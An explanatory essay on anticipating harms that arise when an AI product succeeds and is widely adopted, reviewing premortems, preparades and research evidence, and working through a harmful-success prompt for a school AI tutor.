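# Imagining the harms of a successful AI product before release: premortems, scenario exercises and structured analytic techniques

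## What success-driven harms are and how foresight about them can be measured

A success-driven harm arises because a product works as intended and very many people adopt it. Traffic congestion is a familiar example, since it can occur even when every car works properly and every driver has a legitimate reason to travel. Before releasing an AI product, developers usually look for faults and potential abuse, but neither is the cause of a success-driven harm.

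Such harms are hard to test for before release because they depend on a level of use that does not exist yet, but a team can try to imagine them. Businesses, governments and intelligence agencies have long used structured exercises to think about the future. In these exercises, a team might suppose that its plan has failed and explain why, work through a story of the world some years on, or follow a written procedure for checking its own reasoning. Researchers have tested several of these exercises, often on problems unrelated to AI. Whether they would help a developer foresee the harms of its own success is a narrower question. Answering it requires defining those harms and what counts as foreseeing them.

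### A test for success-driven harm

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case, and accident risk as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. It objects that both ideas direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, and gives the example of the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as the engineers intended, but the interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to start and widen the war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a third category alongside misuse and malfunction, systemic risks from widespread deployment, and warns that a risk can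 belong to more than one category.

Success-driven harms are those that would remain if the product had no faults and every user meant well. A fault here is a departure from what the maker meant the product to do. This definition excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian it failed to recognise, which results from a fault, and a fraudster using a deepfake to empty a bank account, which results from bad intent.

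A product can malfunction even when people use it as intended, so intended use alone is not enough to identify a success-driven harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) sorted thousands of recorded AI incidents partly by whether the product was used for its intended purpose, and their label for intended use also covers harm from a system's errors and biases. That label would apply if a chatbot malfunctioned and gave a wrong dose to a patient who asked in good faith.

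Traffic jams are a clear example of a success-driven harm. Perfect brakes and courteous drivers prevent collisions, but the roads still fill up when many people drive. In a 2022 WIRED article, reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG, Rachel Botsman writes that Karl Benz developed the petrol car to give people speed and freedom and did not consider congestion or air pollution.

Botsman's main example is infinite scroll, the feature that loads more material as a reader nears the bottom of a page. The designer Aza Raskin built it in 2006. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Raskin recalls that he wanted to spare people a pointless click on "next" and was blind to what would happen once companies had an incentive to capture attention. The feature worked as he intended, and people would lose their evenings to the feed even without bugs or malicious users.

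Raskin's two estimates of the time users lose differ widely. The article on WWSG reports that Raskin once calculated that more than a million human lifetimes were wasted a day, while Raskin told Masters of Scale, from memory, that the figure was about half a million a month. The daily figure cannot be right. A lifetime of 80 years is about 700,000 hours, so a million lifetimes come to 700 billion hours, but eight billion people have only 192 billion hours a day between them. The monthly figure works out at a little over two hours a day for each of five billion people, which is possible if nearly all scrolling counts as waste.

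The harm from infinite scroll can be success-driven even if the companies that used it meant ill, because the test concerns faults and users and leaves open how much blame the maker deserves. Courts and regulators have begun to blame the companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube in a case where the plaintiff's lawyers listed infinite scroll among the features they said had addicted her as a child (Guarna, 2026, *A Media History of the Infinite Feed*). A month earlier the European Commission had reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, breaches EU law, which TikTok entirely rejects (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). But a design can be unlawful and still do exactly what its maker wanted.

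A more recent and less clear-cut case is decomp.dev, a hobbyist site that tracked the progress of video game decompilation, which means working back from a finished program to readable source code. Decompiling a game used to take volunteers years, and the site published the percentage completed. On October 15, 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced its closure. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter's explanation that recent AI models can speed up the work a great deal, but "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". In Encounter's account, the progress bar had kept people going when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but it had become "a hollow numbers game". Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, reports that the closure was partial.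 Encounter took down the public index and stopped accepting new projects, but existing projects kept their pages and data.

Some of this harm would remain even if every AI reconstruction were flawless and everyone who made one were considerate. The percentages would still stop measuring human effort, and people with different skills would have less reason to band together. Those two repairs would address Encounter's other complaints, about "bad actors" who copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and gave nothing back, and about opportunists who rushed out ports that barely ran. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter did not consider AI itself the main problem. Because a single event can contain several kinds of harm, the test has to be applied to each one separately. Anyone applying it also has to assume that something counts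 as a harm, and a player who simply wanted to run an old game on a new computer may consider the whole episode a gain.

The strands can be separated at decomp.dev, but hardly at Jazzband, a group of volunteers who maintained open-source software and gave everyone who joined the right to change the code. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it was winding down. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Leidel attributes the closure to a flood of AI-generated spam on the code-hosting site GitHub, where only one in ten AI-generated code proposals met project standards. The curl project, which makes a software tool, had meanwhile stopped paying for reports of security flaws after the share of genuine reports fell below 5%.

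Nine in ten proposals were not good enough and some of the senders were spammers, so both faults and misuse were present. Without them, most of the damage would disappear, since a stream of sound, well-meant proposals is roughly what an open-source project hopes for. By the strict test, then, this is mainly not a success-driven harm. Yet nobody could have foreseen it by looking at one bad proposal, which any maintainer can reject in a minute. Jazzband's openness was safe only until a very large number of people had a tool that wrote plausible code without effort. A team that imagined mass adoption would have had a fair chance of spotting the problem, and might reasonably keep it on the list even though it mostly fails the strict test.

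### Proportional and aggregate harms

Adoption can make a small effect large in two ways, and what a trial before release can reveal depends on which one occurs.

A proportional harm grows in step with the number of users. For example, a companion app might work as designed and lead one user in 100,000 each month to withdraw from family and friends. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including even one case in a month, but with 500 million users there would be 5,000 cases a month. A trial of 300,000 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, but the developer would struggle to recognise it, because people withdraw from their families for many reasons. If one person in 1,000 does so in any month anyway, the developer has to distinguish a rate of 101 per 100,000 from a rate of 100. By the standard formula, that takes a randomised trial with roughly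 160 million people in each group (at 5% significance and 80% power). Developers can estimate the scale of the harm by multiplying its rate by the number of users, but they first have to think of the effect and guess its rate, because no feasible trial would reveal it to them.

An aggregate harm appears only once a large share of people use the product. For example, if a road lets through 2,000 cars an hour, then in a simplified model nobody waits at 500 cars an hour, or at 1,900. At 2,200 the queue grows by 200 cars every hour, and after two hours a driver joining it waits 12 minutes. Adding another 200 cars an hour, an increase of 9%, doubles that wait to 24 minutes. These delays can't be predicted by multiplying the delay at 500 cars an hour, because that delay is zero.

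Aggregate harms depend more on the share of people in one place who use a product than on the total number of users. A thousand test drivers will cause a queue if they all take one road within the same fifteen minutes, but not if they are scattered across a country. A developer could sometimes test for such harms by releasing a product to nearly everyone in one school or town instead of to a few people everywhere. This works only if the harm can occur within a single school or town, which rules out changes in the job market or in the public's shared stock of information.

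The hours people lose to infinite scroll are mostly a proportional harm, since each user loses them independently of the others. The harm at decomp.dev was aggregate, because a single hobbyist with a good model would only have finished a game early.

### Three families of technique

Founders whose products did harm at scale often tell Botsman that they could not have imagined it, according to the article on WWSG. The designer Bowles doubts this in *From unintended to unconsidered*, pointing out that technology teams readily imagine how millions of users will strain their servers but give up on imagining how the product will affect those users. On this view, the teams did not consider the consequences, and a team that practised looking for them would find some, though never all.

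Company filings offer a little evidence about which risks firms consider. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether, in 1,901 incidents involving companies that report to the US securities regulator, the company had already warned investors of that type of risk. It had done so for 62% of system failures and for 1% of what they call social system harms, which cover damage to the information ecosystem, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. This gap is weak support for Bowles's complaint. Disinformation usually involves misuse, so social system harms overlap only partly with success-driven harms. Companies must also disclose the risks that matter to investors, so an executive could foresee a harm to the public and have no duty to mention it.

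If teams can look for the harms a product's success could cause but mostly do not, a procedure that makes them look might help. Three kinds have received the most attention: premortems, scenario exercises and structured analytic techniques.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The method appeals to busy teams largely because it is quick and needs no special materials. The usual wording is awkward for success-driven harms because the product did not fail.

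Scenario exercises use one or more detailed stories of the future to test a plan or a judgement. Participants write the stories or receive them ready-made, then work out how the plan would fare in each. A story can show how causes interact, which a list of risks seldom does. For example, a popular feature may lead competitors to copy it, and the copies may change what users expect.

Structured analytic techniques are written step-by-step procedures that intelligence agencies use to make their analysts' reasoning more rigorous, for instance by having them weigh each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. The designers of these techniques mainly worried that analysts would settle on one answer too soon. Some catalogues of the techniques also include premortems and scenarios.

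### What a study of foresight can measure

Someone who claims that an exercise "works" may mean any of six things:

- people list more harms;
- the list is better, in the opinion of judges or when compared with what later happened;
- people are less confident in their plan, or more confident in their forecast;
- the probabilities they give are more accurate;
- they make a different decision;
- the outcome is better.

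Counting the harms that an exercise identifies doesn't show whether it improved outcomes, because any step between identifying a harm and preventing it can fail. Researchers may still rely on the count because it takes only an afternoon, whereas comparing outcomes takes many releases and several years.

A longer list of possible harms doesn't necessarily show better foresight. If a product goes on to cause five success-driven harms, and the team listed ten possible harms before an exercise, including three of the five, then it caught 60% of the real harms and 30% of its items came true. If the team lists twenty after the exercise but still includes only those three, it catches the same 60%, but only 15% of its items come true, and somebody has to read and discuss ten more that don't. Judges can rate a list for plausibility before the release, but the harm that matters may be the one that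 sounded far-fetched. Scoring the list after the release has its own bias, because incident databases rely on press coverage, as Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge, and the press is more likely to report a car crash than the slow decline of a hobby.

A good list need not change how confident anyone feels. A team can write down a serious harm and remain exactly as sure of its launch as before, perhaps because dealing with that harm looks like another department's job. Nor is lower confidence always an improvement. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. If a team gives an event the probability p, and events of that sort really happen with frequency q, its expected score is

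q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is uncertainty that the team can remove only by learning to tell one case from another. The second is the penalty for a forecast that differs from the actual rate. Suppose an exercise lowers a team's confidence that a launch will do no serious harm from 90% to 70%. Whether this improves the team's expected score depends on how often such launches go well. The score improves from 0.25 to 0.21 if 70% of them do, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.13 if 90% do.

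Researchers also look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A team can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which launches are dangerous, if it gives every launch a 90% chance of going well and 90% of them do.

A more accurate estimate of a harm's probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold for choosing differently. If a harm would be five times as bad as the delay that prevents it, delaying is worthwhile once the probability of the harm exceeds 20%. A team that corrects its estimate from 5% to 15% has improved it considerably but should still release on time. People may also go ahead despite knowing about a danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they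 feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Imagining crashes beforehand might not have persuaded them to switch it back on.

Even when foresight changes a decision, it may not change the outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the level of risk would hardly change if one person or company behaved differently, because the same incentives act on everyone else. If Raskin had foreseen everything and shelved infinite scroll, another designer could well have built it. His remark to Masters of Scale that good intentions were "sort of irrelevant" is consistent with this. But a remedy may be very easy for whoever controls the product. The designer who released infinite scroll testified in Tennessee's 2026 trial against Meta that a time delay that broke its hold on users took fewer than ten lines of code, according to Law360's *Instagram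 Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. Foresight could have been very useful in that case, provided that the company wanted people to scroll less.

Outcomes are also the hardest thing on the list to measure. If a team predicts a harm, adds a safeguard and then sees no harm, either the safeguard worked or the harm was never coming. Researchers can't tell which from one release, but they could by comparing many similar releases, some with the exercise and some without. They can at least study proportional harms by comparing users with non-users, but that doesn't work for aggregate harms, because these affect non-users too. For example, traffic caused by a popular new car also delays drivers who never bought one.

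## The premortem: imagining that a plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams and was running sessions by the early 2000s. The name is a play on "postmortem". A medical postmortem can help others but comes too late for the patient, so Klein moved the examination to the start of a project, when the team can still change its plan.

### Klein's procedure

A session has five steps, as Klein described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), an article for the Harvard Business Review:

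1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For the next few minutes, the team members work independently, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They should include the kind they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason. The others each add a different one, and the rounds continue until the team has recorded them all.
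5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks the team to assume that the plan has failed and to explain what went wrong. Team members can't reply that the plan is fine, as they could in an ordinary critique, where the leader asks what might go wrong.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, tried the method shortly after Klein's article appeared. The practical details they have since worked out are in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy. The paper recommends adding a few "wild card" members who have broad experience and no direct connection to the project. The silent writing can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on once fewer than a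 fifth of the team are writing at the same time. The whole team then works out a response to each risk. If the team needs a ranking, each person places about three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. A session takes about three hours.

Klein's instruction doesn't define failure, so the facilitator has to. At Savannah River, the facilitator describes a project that ran far over budget and past its deadline, leading to lawsuits and job losses. A team that had imagined infinite scroll failing in this way would probably have written that the feature crashed browsers or that nobody liked it. The team could still have thought of the evenings users lost to scrolling, since popular products attract lawsuits too, but only as a source of trouble for the company.

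### Certainty and permission

Klein's article contains two explanations of why a premortem should work. The first is that people think harder about a failure when they treat it as certain. Someone asked whether a plan could fail can answer "probably not" and stop, but someone told that it has failed needs to find a cause. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. If this explanation is right, the exercise should work even for a person alone.

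The second explanation, which applies only to groups, is that a premortem gives people permission to dissent. Klein thinks projects fail partly because people who know the weak points are reluctant to mention them while everyone else is enthusiastic. In a premortem, the leader tells the group to imagine that the project has failed, so listing its weaknesses becomes part of the task.

Klein's anecdotes mostly support the second explanation. In a project to bring new algorithms to military planners of air campaigns, one team member sat silently through a lengthy kickoff meeting. During the premortem, he pointed out that one algorithm would not fit easily on some of the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run when users needed quick results. It turned out that the developers already had a powerful shortcut, which they too had been reluctant to mention. In another organisation,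 a senior executive wrote that a research project had "failed" because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

McDermott (2023), on a blog of the research organisation MITRE, describes feeling the same reluctance. At a masterclass in 2022, Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and then asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but, like everyone else, said nothing, and realised only later that the silence was part of the lesson. In a premortem some twenty years earlier, McDermott had instead felt pressure to say something insightful to prove worthy of being there. The exercise may work partly because it lets people impress their colleagues by criticising the plan.

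In each of these stories, somebody present already knew about the problem, and a premortem is well suited to bringing out that kind of knowledge. But a harm that appears only after mass adoption may be unknown to everyone on the team. They would then have to work it out from scratch, so most of the premortem's benefit would have to come from treating the failure as certain, or from an outsider who has seen something similar elsewhere.

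### Where the 30% figure comes from

People who recommend premortems often cite a number to support them. Klein writes in his article that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and attributes the finding to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

Mitchell and colleagues' finding was narrower than Klein's sentence suggests. According to the online chapter *The premortem*, which compares the two, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The study did not assess the quality of those reasons, so it does not support Klein's word "correctly". It also could not have tested the five-step team procedure, because Klein developed that later from the idea of prospective hindsight.

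The difference matters in practice because the extra reasons may add little of use. To establish Klein's version, researchers would need to compare people's reasons with a reliable account of what caused outcomes that really happened. Klein's version could well be true, but it doesn't follow from the 1989 result.

Later writers have mostly taken the figure from Klein. The EFCOG paper, which reprints Klein's article as an attachment, says studies show an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) advises designers of machine-learning systems to hold a premortem because it can make them 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and cites both Klein and the 1989 paper. A developer who took the figure at face value would expect a premortem to catch nearly a third more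 of the real problems.

### What happens to confidence

Several experiments have tested the premortem itself, most often by measuring how confident people feel about a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza (swine flu) under five conditions. Some students did a premortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. According to the summary in *The premortem*, confidence fell about twice as much after a premortem as after either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

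The cons-only condition makes this experiment informative because those students also looked for objections, so criticism alone can't explain the extra fall in confidence. Veinott and colleagues attribute it to the combination of certainty that the plan has failed and a focus on the reasons for failure. But students who have just been told that the plan failed may also guess that the experimenters expect their next rating to be lower.

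Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, ran two smaller experiments on a more mundane plan. Students imagined that their university's IT department had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords. In the first experiment, with 53 students, confidence fell more among those who did a premortem than among those who did a filler task or imagined that the plan had succeeded. The difference was large by the conventions of psychology (d = 0.81). However, the students who did the filler task did not evaluate the plan at all, so comparing them with the premortem group can't show whether a premortem lowers confidence more than other kinds of criticism would.

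The second experiment bears on whether premortems work by giving people permission to criticise. In it, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group. Keysor and colleagues expected the groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. This fits the view that premortems work mainly by having people treat failure as certain, but the evidence is weak. With about 21 students in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. The students also had no reason to fear criticising an email from the IT department, whereas an engineer may have good reason to hesitate before criticising a launch that the chief executive has announced.

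Lower confidence helps only people who were too confident to begin with, though there is some reason to think that most are. Keysor and colleagues point to earlier research on the planning fallacy, in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take. But nobody carried out the plans in these experiments, so they cannot show whether the students' first or second ratings were more accurate.

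The leader of a premortem announces a failure whether the plan is good or bad, so the announcement contains no information about the plan. Only the reasons people then think of can justify changing their minds about it. If a team is 80% confident in each of two launches, one with a 90% chance of going well and one with a 50% chance, its average penalty for inaccurate probabilities is 0.05 under the second term of the Brier formula given earlier. If a premortem lowers confidence in both launches to 60%, the average penalty is still 0.05, because the team is less overconfident about the risky launch but more underconfident about the safe one. If confidence falls to 60% only for the risky launch, the penalty drops to 0.01.

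A release team needs the second kind of effect. In each of these experiments, all the students judged the same plan. To test for this effect, researchers could instead give some people a sound plan and others a flawed one, then check whether a premortem widens the gap in confidence between the two groups.

### Better lists and better performance

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to measuring foresight in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, published in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team received training in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then worked on the same scenario, in which engineers add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify the risks and recommend changes to the plan.

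A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both. The panel scored the recommended changes in a similar way, for creativity and usefulness. The scenario came from a real case in which the people responsible had missed some serious risks, and the panel checked whether any team had found them.

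*The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found more quality risks, proposed more effective changes and were better at identifying the risks that had been missed in reality. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons because the participants were experienced professionals, the alternative was a method that companies use, and part of the scoring relied on what had happened rather than what sounded likely.

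The trial was small. With four to six people in each team, the 101 participants formed between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. Members of a team influence one another, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people. The historical check may also have favoured the premortem. In a real project, the leader only pretends that the plan has failed, but here the announcement was close to the truth because the scenario came from a case with serious unforeseen problems. The premortem teams therefore started with a correct hint that the brainstorming teams lacked. A fairer test would include cases that went well and also count false alarms.

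The torpedo's risks were also risks to the project. An engineer who understands fuses can reason about why a fuse might fail. Foreseeing how a working product will affect a society where nearly everyone uses it requires different knowledge, and a team of engineers may have little of it.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a field experiment that measured how well people carried out their plans. At Michigan Technological University, 48 officer cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the result.

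A premortem can improve outcomes, at least when a team carries out its own plan immediately and can see its mistakes. A developer trying to foresee the harms of a product's success is in a much worse position, because the effects may take years to appear and will depend partly on millions of users and rival companies.

Other experiments at the same university compared the premortem with a similar method in which people consider a worst-case scenario. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the categories of reasons also differed between the methods. The second result suggests that the premortem may help people imagine an unfamiliar future, but the difference in categories may matter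 more. A small change in the instruction apparently changes which kinds of problem people look for, so the usual wording may not prompt them to look for the harms of success.

*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports a series of studies in which premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more inclined to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. A team imagining the harms of a popular app might similarly blame users' lack of self-control or competitors who copied the feature. These explanations could be true but would give the project manager little to change.

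### Thirty-nine premortems at a nuclear site

The largest record of premortems in ordinary use comes from Savannah River. EFCOG's task team reviewed 39 sessions held there over nearly eight years, in which staff identified 1,232 risks. Sessions averaged 32 risks and ranged from 11 to 60. For projects, identifying and recording a risk took about three and a half minutes. The task team concluded that premortems identify risks far more efficiently than other techniques.

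The paper also reports that premortems had identified 313 (74%) of the 425 risks that ended up in project risk registers. The staff found the rest later by reviewing each part of the project in turn.

The 74% is less impressive than it looks because the premortem always came first. Whichever method is used first will turn up the obvious risks, leaving fewer for the second to add. To compare the methods, the contractors would have had to reverse the order on some projects, or have separate teams use each method on the same project. The risks found in the later reviews were also about as serious as those found in the premortems, with similar proportions of major, moderate and low risks.

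The numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many of a premortem's risks are kept. EFCOG graded the risks from 19 projects, and project sessions produced 34 risks on average, which would make about 650 in all. If the 313 risks in the registers come from those same projects, staff had removed about half of the original items, either by merging duplicates or by dropping items they thought were not worth tracking.

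EFCOG compared the premortem lists with a second list, not with the problems that later occurred. After eight years, some of the 1,232 risks had presumably materialised, along with problems that nobody had listed. A site that kept its premortem lists and a record of later problems could work out what share of those problems the premortems had identified. An AI developer could do the same with its past releases, and would learn more from that than from counting the risks listed.

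### Premortems with language models

A language model can list reasons for failure in seconds, so a developer might wonder whether the meeting is necessary. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) took a first step towards an answer with a qualitative case study that compared students' evaluations of a plan with one by GPT-4. Such a comparison can show how similar the two sets of reasons are, but not which set contains the reasons that would come true.

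Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, did check a premortem's results against events, though the results were forecasts and not lists of harms. They gave four models 100 questions about the near future, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and tried 37 additions to a plain request for a probability, one of which was a premortem. In their main analysis, the premortem improved the average Brier score by 0.008, which is well within the range of chance. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A simpler analysis gave an improvement of 0.013, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of prompts they had tried.

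The premortem did not make the models more cautious either. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request, so if anything they became slightly more decisive. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, which might make better use of the instruction. But an effect that psychologists have found in students does not necessarily carry over to a model.

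More recent work gives a reason to be careful with a model's first list. Reber, Reber and colleagues (*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, 2026) asked models to name in advance the questions that their own forecasts would disagree on and that could change the conclusion. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model read the scouting reports it would later use to forecast the winner. The researchers then had it write nine forecasts of each game and extracted the points on which those forecasts differed.

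The two lists had little in common. For one game, the model predicted that a crucial question would be whether free throws became decisive, but its forecasts actually differed over details such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. When Reber and colleagues grouped equivalent questions, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with the 39.2% expected if the questions had been shuffled between the lists at random. They found the same pattern with 15 questions about current affairs, and asking the model to be more specific did not raise the overlap.

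This suggests that a model asked for "the main risks" may give sensible generalities and leave out considerations that would emerge if it worked through the case several times. However, this was not a test of premortems, and a point on which forecasts differ doesn't necessarily decide a game. A team that wants a model's help might still do better to ask for many complete accounts of how the launch went wrong and compare them.

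Even a very good list would provide only part of what Klein wanted from the session. In his account, team members also learn from one another, feel valued for noticing a weakness and become quicker to spot early signs of trouble once the project is under way. Someone also has to reveal what the plan leaves out. Given the plan for the air-campaign software, a model might have suggested that an algorithm would run too slowly on a laptop. It could not have described the shortcut, because the developers had been reluctant to mention it.

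## Imagining success instead of failure

In Klein's premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed. Researchers have also tried announcing that the plan has succeeded and asking people to explain why, an exercise they call a preparade or a promortem. Imagining success seems relevant to success-driven harms, since these occur only if people adopt the product, but explaining why a product succeeded is a different task from working out what its success did to people.

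### What happens when people imagine success

The password-change experiment by Keysor and colleagues compared a promortem with a premortem and a filler task. Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed significantly from the filler group's. But the experiment split just 53 students between the three conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of imagining success.

Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change in procedure led to "better idea generation", but the results they report are students' ratings of their confidence in the plan and their understanding of it. They left it to later studies to examine the reasons and solutions that people give. A developer would mainly want to know whether imagining success brings different problems to mind, which the ratings can't show.

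Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer compared the two frames on a much larger scale in *Problems with Premortems*, with 2,345 people in three preregistered studies and a pilot. In the main studies, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people predicted how many of 20 anagrams they would solve. After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants listed at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. They could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising the prediction. Depending on the study, the comparison groups did a preparade, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

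The premortem lowered confidence and led people to blame outside causes, most clearly in comparison with the preparade. Gandhi and colleagues call this self-serving because people attributed imagined failures to circumstances more than they did imagined successes. This difference doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Luck matters a great deal in a basketball playoff, so the people who blamed it may have been partly right.

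More worrying for a release team, the premortem made people less sure of themselves but did not lead them to do more than the other groups to improve their results, even though three of the four studies paid people for doing well. However, these were individuals with personal goals, and a project manager who leaves a meeting with a list of 30 risks has a stronger reason to act.

If a product succeeds but causes harm, a team could credit its own design for the product's popularity and blame users for the harm, even if the same feature caused both. Asking everyone to name at least one cause of the harm that the team controls might help, though these studies did not test that.

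### Whether "failed" hides the harms of success

There is a simple argument that a standard premortem will miss success-driven harms:

1. When a team hears that its product has failed, it thinks of commercial or technical failure.
2. A success-driven harm occurs only if the product works as intended and very many people adopt it.
3. So the prompt steers the team away from the futures in which such harms occur.

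Some evidence suggests that product teams do read "failed" in this narrow way. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Most of the reasons concerned how well the team would execute the design, how its members communicated and whether the game was too complex, such as having too many levels. Harm to players was not among the main themes, although a very successful game can make players lose sleep and neglect schoolwork. The teams may have seen little chance of a mass audience, so the study is only weak evidence about a company that expects one.

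Klein's own examples, a slow algorithm and a missing business case, are failures of the same kind. But how people interpret "failed" probably depends on the plan's purpose. The students who judged a swine flu lockdown could hardly have imagined its failure without thinking of harm to the public, because the plan was meant to prevent that harm. A product team usually has the narrower goal of shipping something that works and that people want.

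The second premise follows from the definition of a success-driven harm, but some failures involve mass adoption too. A free product can have 100 million users and lose money on each one, or spread for five years and then fail because of lawsuits. A team that imagines such a future may notice harm to users, but it is less likely to notice harms that never affect the company. For example, hobbyists lost their reason to decompile games together, but nobody was going to sue an AI developer over that.

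The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because the word "failed" might simply not draw attention to success-driven harms, rather than draw attention away from them. To find out which, researchers would have to compare how many success-driven harms people list when they hear "failed" and when they answer a neutral question. Gandhi and colleagues had a neutral condition in some of their studies, but the classification they report is whether a reason was within the person's control.

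A defender of the premortem could reply that the leader can define failure to include harm to society. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Sample Design Workflow* already recommends something similar, a "Technical and Ethical Pre-Mortem" when a team assesses whether its idea is feasible. A team told to imagine an ethical failure can't answer with missed deadlines, but it may still answer with faults or misuse, such as a data leak, a biased model or fraud.

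To rule those out, the leader has to add that the product worked as intended, that its users meant well and that very many people adopted it. The result is a harmful-success prompt, an instruction to imagine that wide adoption of the product did harm. This is still a premortem, with the failure specified, so the reply refutes the claim that premortems can't reveal harms caused by success. In practice, though, the usual wording doesn't mention such harms, and somebody has to remember to change it.

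### Three prompts for an AI tutor

Suppose a school system is about to give every student an AI tutor. The table shows three prompts the team could use, with invented examples of answers to each.

| Prompt | Wording | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | "It is two years from now, and the tutor has failed. Why?" | Students ignored it. It made mistakes in algebra. Teachers didn't trust it. |
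| Success | "It is two years from now, and nearly every student uses the tutor each week. Why did it succeed?" | It answers at midnight. It knows the course materials. Students can ask without embarrassment. |
| Harmful success | "Nearly every student uses the tutor each week, and it works as we intended. Students are worse off because of it. How did that happen?" | Students stopped struggling with hard problems. They stopped asking teachers and classmates. Schools cut their human tutors. |

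The success prompt has the team imagine the right future, but the answers are mostly selling points. Someone still has to work out what harm each selling point might cause. For instance, a student who can get an answer at midnight may give up on a problem after two minutes, and one who can ask without embarrassment may never speak to the teacher. With the harmful-success prompt, the team looks for these harms directly.

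It can also reveal both kinds of harm from success. Lost practice is proportional, since each student who relies on the tutor learns less regardless of what other students do. The loss of human tutors is aggregate, because a school won't cut them until most students have stopped seeing them.

Two randomised trials published in 2026 suggest which answers would have been useful. In *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), students in 18 Tennessee middle schools used the maths site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, close to what earlier research found for Khan Academy without the AI.

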